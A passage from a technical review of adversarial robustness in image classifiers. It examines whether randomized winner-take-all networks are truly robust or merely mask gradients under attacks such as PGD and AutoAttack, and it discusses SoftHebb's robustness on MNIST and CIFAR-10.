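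Panousis and colleagues offered two more pieces of evidence that the networks had become less sensitive. First, the average winning probabilities for each class were nearly the same on clean and attacked images. That would also happen if the attack had failed to find a useful direction, and averages can stay the same while the winners for individual images change. Second, the decision boundary appeared to be farther from the data, but they measured this distance with a version of DeepFool, which relies on gradients and so has the same problem as PGD.

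A more direct test would be to fix the random numbers and attack the resulting deterministic network. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, did this with three other randomized defences. Two were about as robust with fixed randomness as with fresh randomness. The third, which adds noise to an image and removes it again with a diffusion model, had 88% accuracy under attack with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. They concluded that most of the robustness came from the deterministic parts of these defences. The case for real robustness in a random LWTA network would be much stronger if it kept about 80% accuracy with its draws fixed, under an attack that uses soft weights to get past the hard choices.

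Averaging many predictions would also remove the randomness. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test of a randomized defence has to target the average classifier, which is deterministic. Evaluators typically used 10 to 30 draws, but the defence in that paper needed about 150 for a stable result. Panousis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 predictions came from a single draw.

### Counting success when an attacker can retry

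With one draw per prediction, an accuracy of 82.60% could mean that the network always labels 82.6% of the attacked images correctly and always gets the rest wrong, or that it has an 82.6% chance of getting each image right on each attempt. If an attacker submits every image ten times and succeeds if any attempt is misclassified, accuracy would stay at 82.6% in the first case but fall to 15% in the second.

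If the network labels an image correctly with probability $p$, the chance that it does so $N$ times in a row is $p^N$, which shrinks as the attacker makes more attempts. Lucas and colleagues call this weakness the "Nag Factor". They showed that it reduces the accuracy of randomized smoothing, even when each prediction is a vote among 100 noisy copies, but doesn't affect a version with fixed noise. Tramèr and colleagues found that one randomized classifier mislabelled unaltered images 5–10% of the time, so an attacker only had to keep submitting the same image until it was mislabelled.

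Random outputs can also make a network look *less* robust than its average prediction is. Each of AutoAttack's four attacks is another opportunity for an error, and some of those errors may be due to chance. This could explain why the narrowest network scored 74.71% under ordinary AutoAttack but 76.15% under the stronger of the two attacks with EoT.

Randomness can weaken the Square Attack, AutoAttack's gradient-free component. If one random draw of winners makes a poor perturbation look like the best so far, the attack may then reject better ones. The Square Attack is therefore a weaker check for gradient masking in these networks than it was for k-WTA.

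Nobody outside the group appears to have published a test of these networks, so the 82.60% remains unconfirmed. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) documents a different defence that combines extreme gradient masking with simple randomization, and notes that there is little research on AutoAttack's weaknesses. The evidence suggests masking, but no one has shown that an attack can reduce these networks' accuracy to that of ordinary adversarial training.

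### Soft competition learned without labels

Units can also compete without a hard or random choice of winner. *SoftHebb* (Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues, 2021) lets every unit in a layer pass on a share of the output, with larger shares for units that match the input better. It rescales the input $x$ to length 1, and training brings each unit's weight vector $w_k$ to length 1, so the match $u_k = w_k \cdot x$ measures how similar the directions of the two vectors are. A softmax turns the matches, plus a learned constant for each unit, into shares $y_k$ that add up to 1.

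The layer learns without labels. Its rule is Hebbian, which means that each weight changes according to the activity of the two units it connects:

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k + \eta\, y_k\, (x - u_k w_k),$$

where η is the step size. Each weight vector settles on the average direction of a cluster of inputs. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $\lVert x - w_k \rVert^2 = 2 - 2u_k$, so the best match is also the closest weight vector. The layer is therefore a soft nearest-prototype rule with unlabelled prototypes. The update resembles LVQ1's pull, except that every unit moves according to its share and nothing pushes prototypes away.

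Moraitis and colleagues trained 2,000 such units on MNIST and put an ordinary linear classifier on top, which did use labels. They compared it with a conventional network of the same size and trained neither network adversarially. Clean accuracy was 97.80% for SoftHebb and 98.65% for the conventional network. Under PGD with 200 steps and five random starts, the conventional network's accuracy fell to about 50% at a budget of 16/255 and to zero by 64/255, where SoftHebb's accuracy was still about 50%. They don't name the norm, but the budget sizes suggest ℓ∞.

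Some of this robustness is probably real. The perturbed images that fooled SoftHebb looked like different digits, such as a 4 that had turned into a 0, much as they did for GLVQ. The softmax is also too mild to cause the rounding problem that hid the weakness of the Max-Mahalanobis centres. Moraitis and colleagues used a base of 1,000 instead of $e$, and the matches lie between −1 and 1, so ignoring the learned constants, one unit's share is at most a million times another's. But they report no results for gradient-free attacks or AutoAttack. The robustness is also modest for MNIST, where GLVQ with ℓ∞ distances has a much higher certified accuracy at a larger budget.

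The softmax in SoftHebb's hidden layer doesn't fully explain its robustness, because a conventionally trained network with the same softmax was less robust. With 100 units each, SoftHebb was also more robust than principal component analysis and K-means, which represents the data by cluster averages. But those two methods used ReLU, because they were inaccurate with softmax, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the learned weights from that of the activation function.

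On CIFAR-10, SoftHebb had a clean accuracy of 50.27%, about the same as GLVQ and PNPC on raw pixels. Moraitis and colleagues report no attacks for this dataset. *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* (2022), which develops a multilayer version of SoftHebb, describes the original as uncompetitive on such photographs. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) tested another brain-inspired learning rule with FGSM and PGD. It reports that accuracy under PGD was stable up to a perturbation size of 0.1 and declined linearly beyond that.
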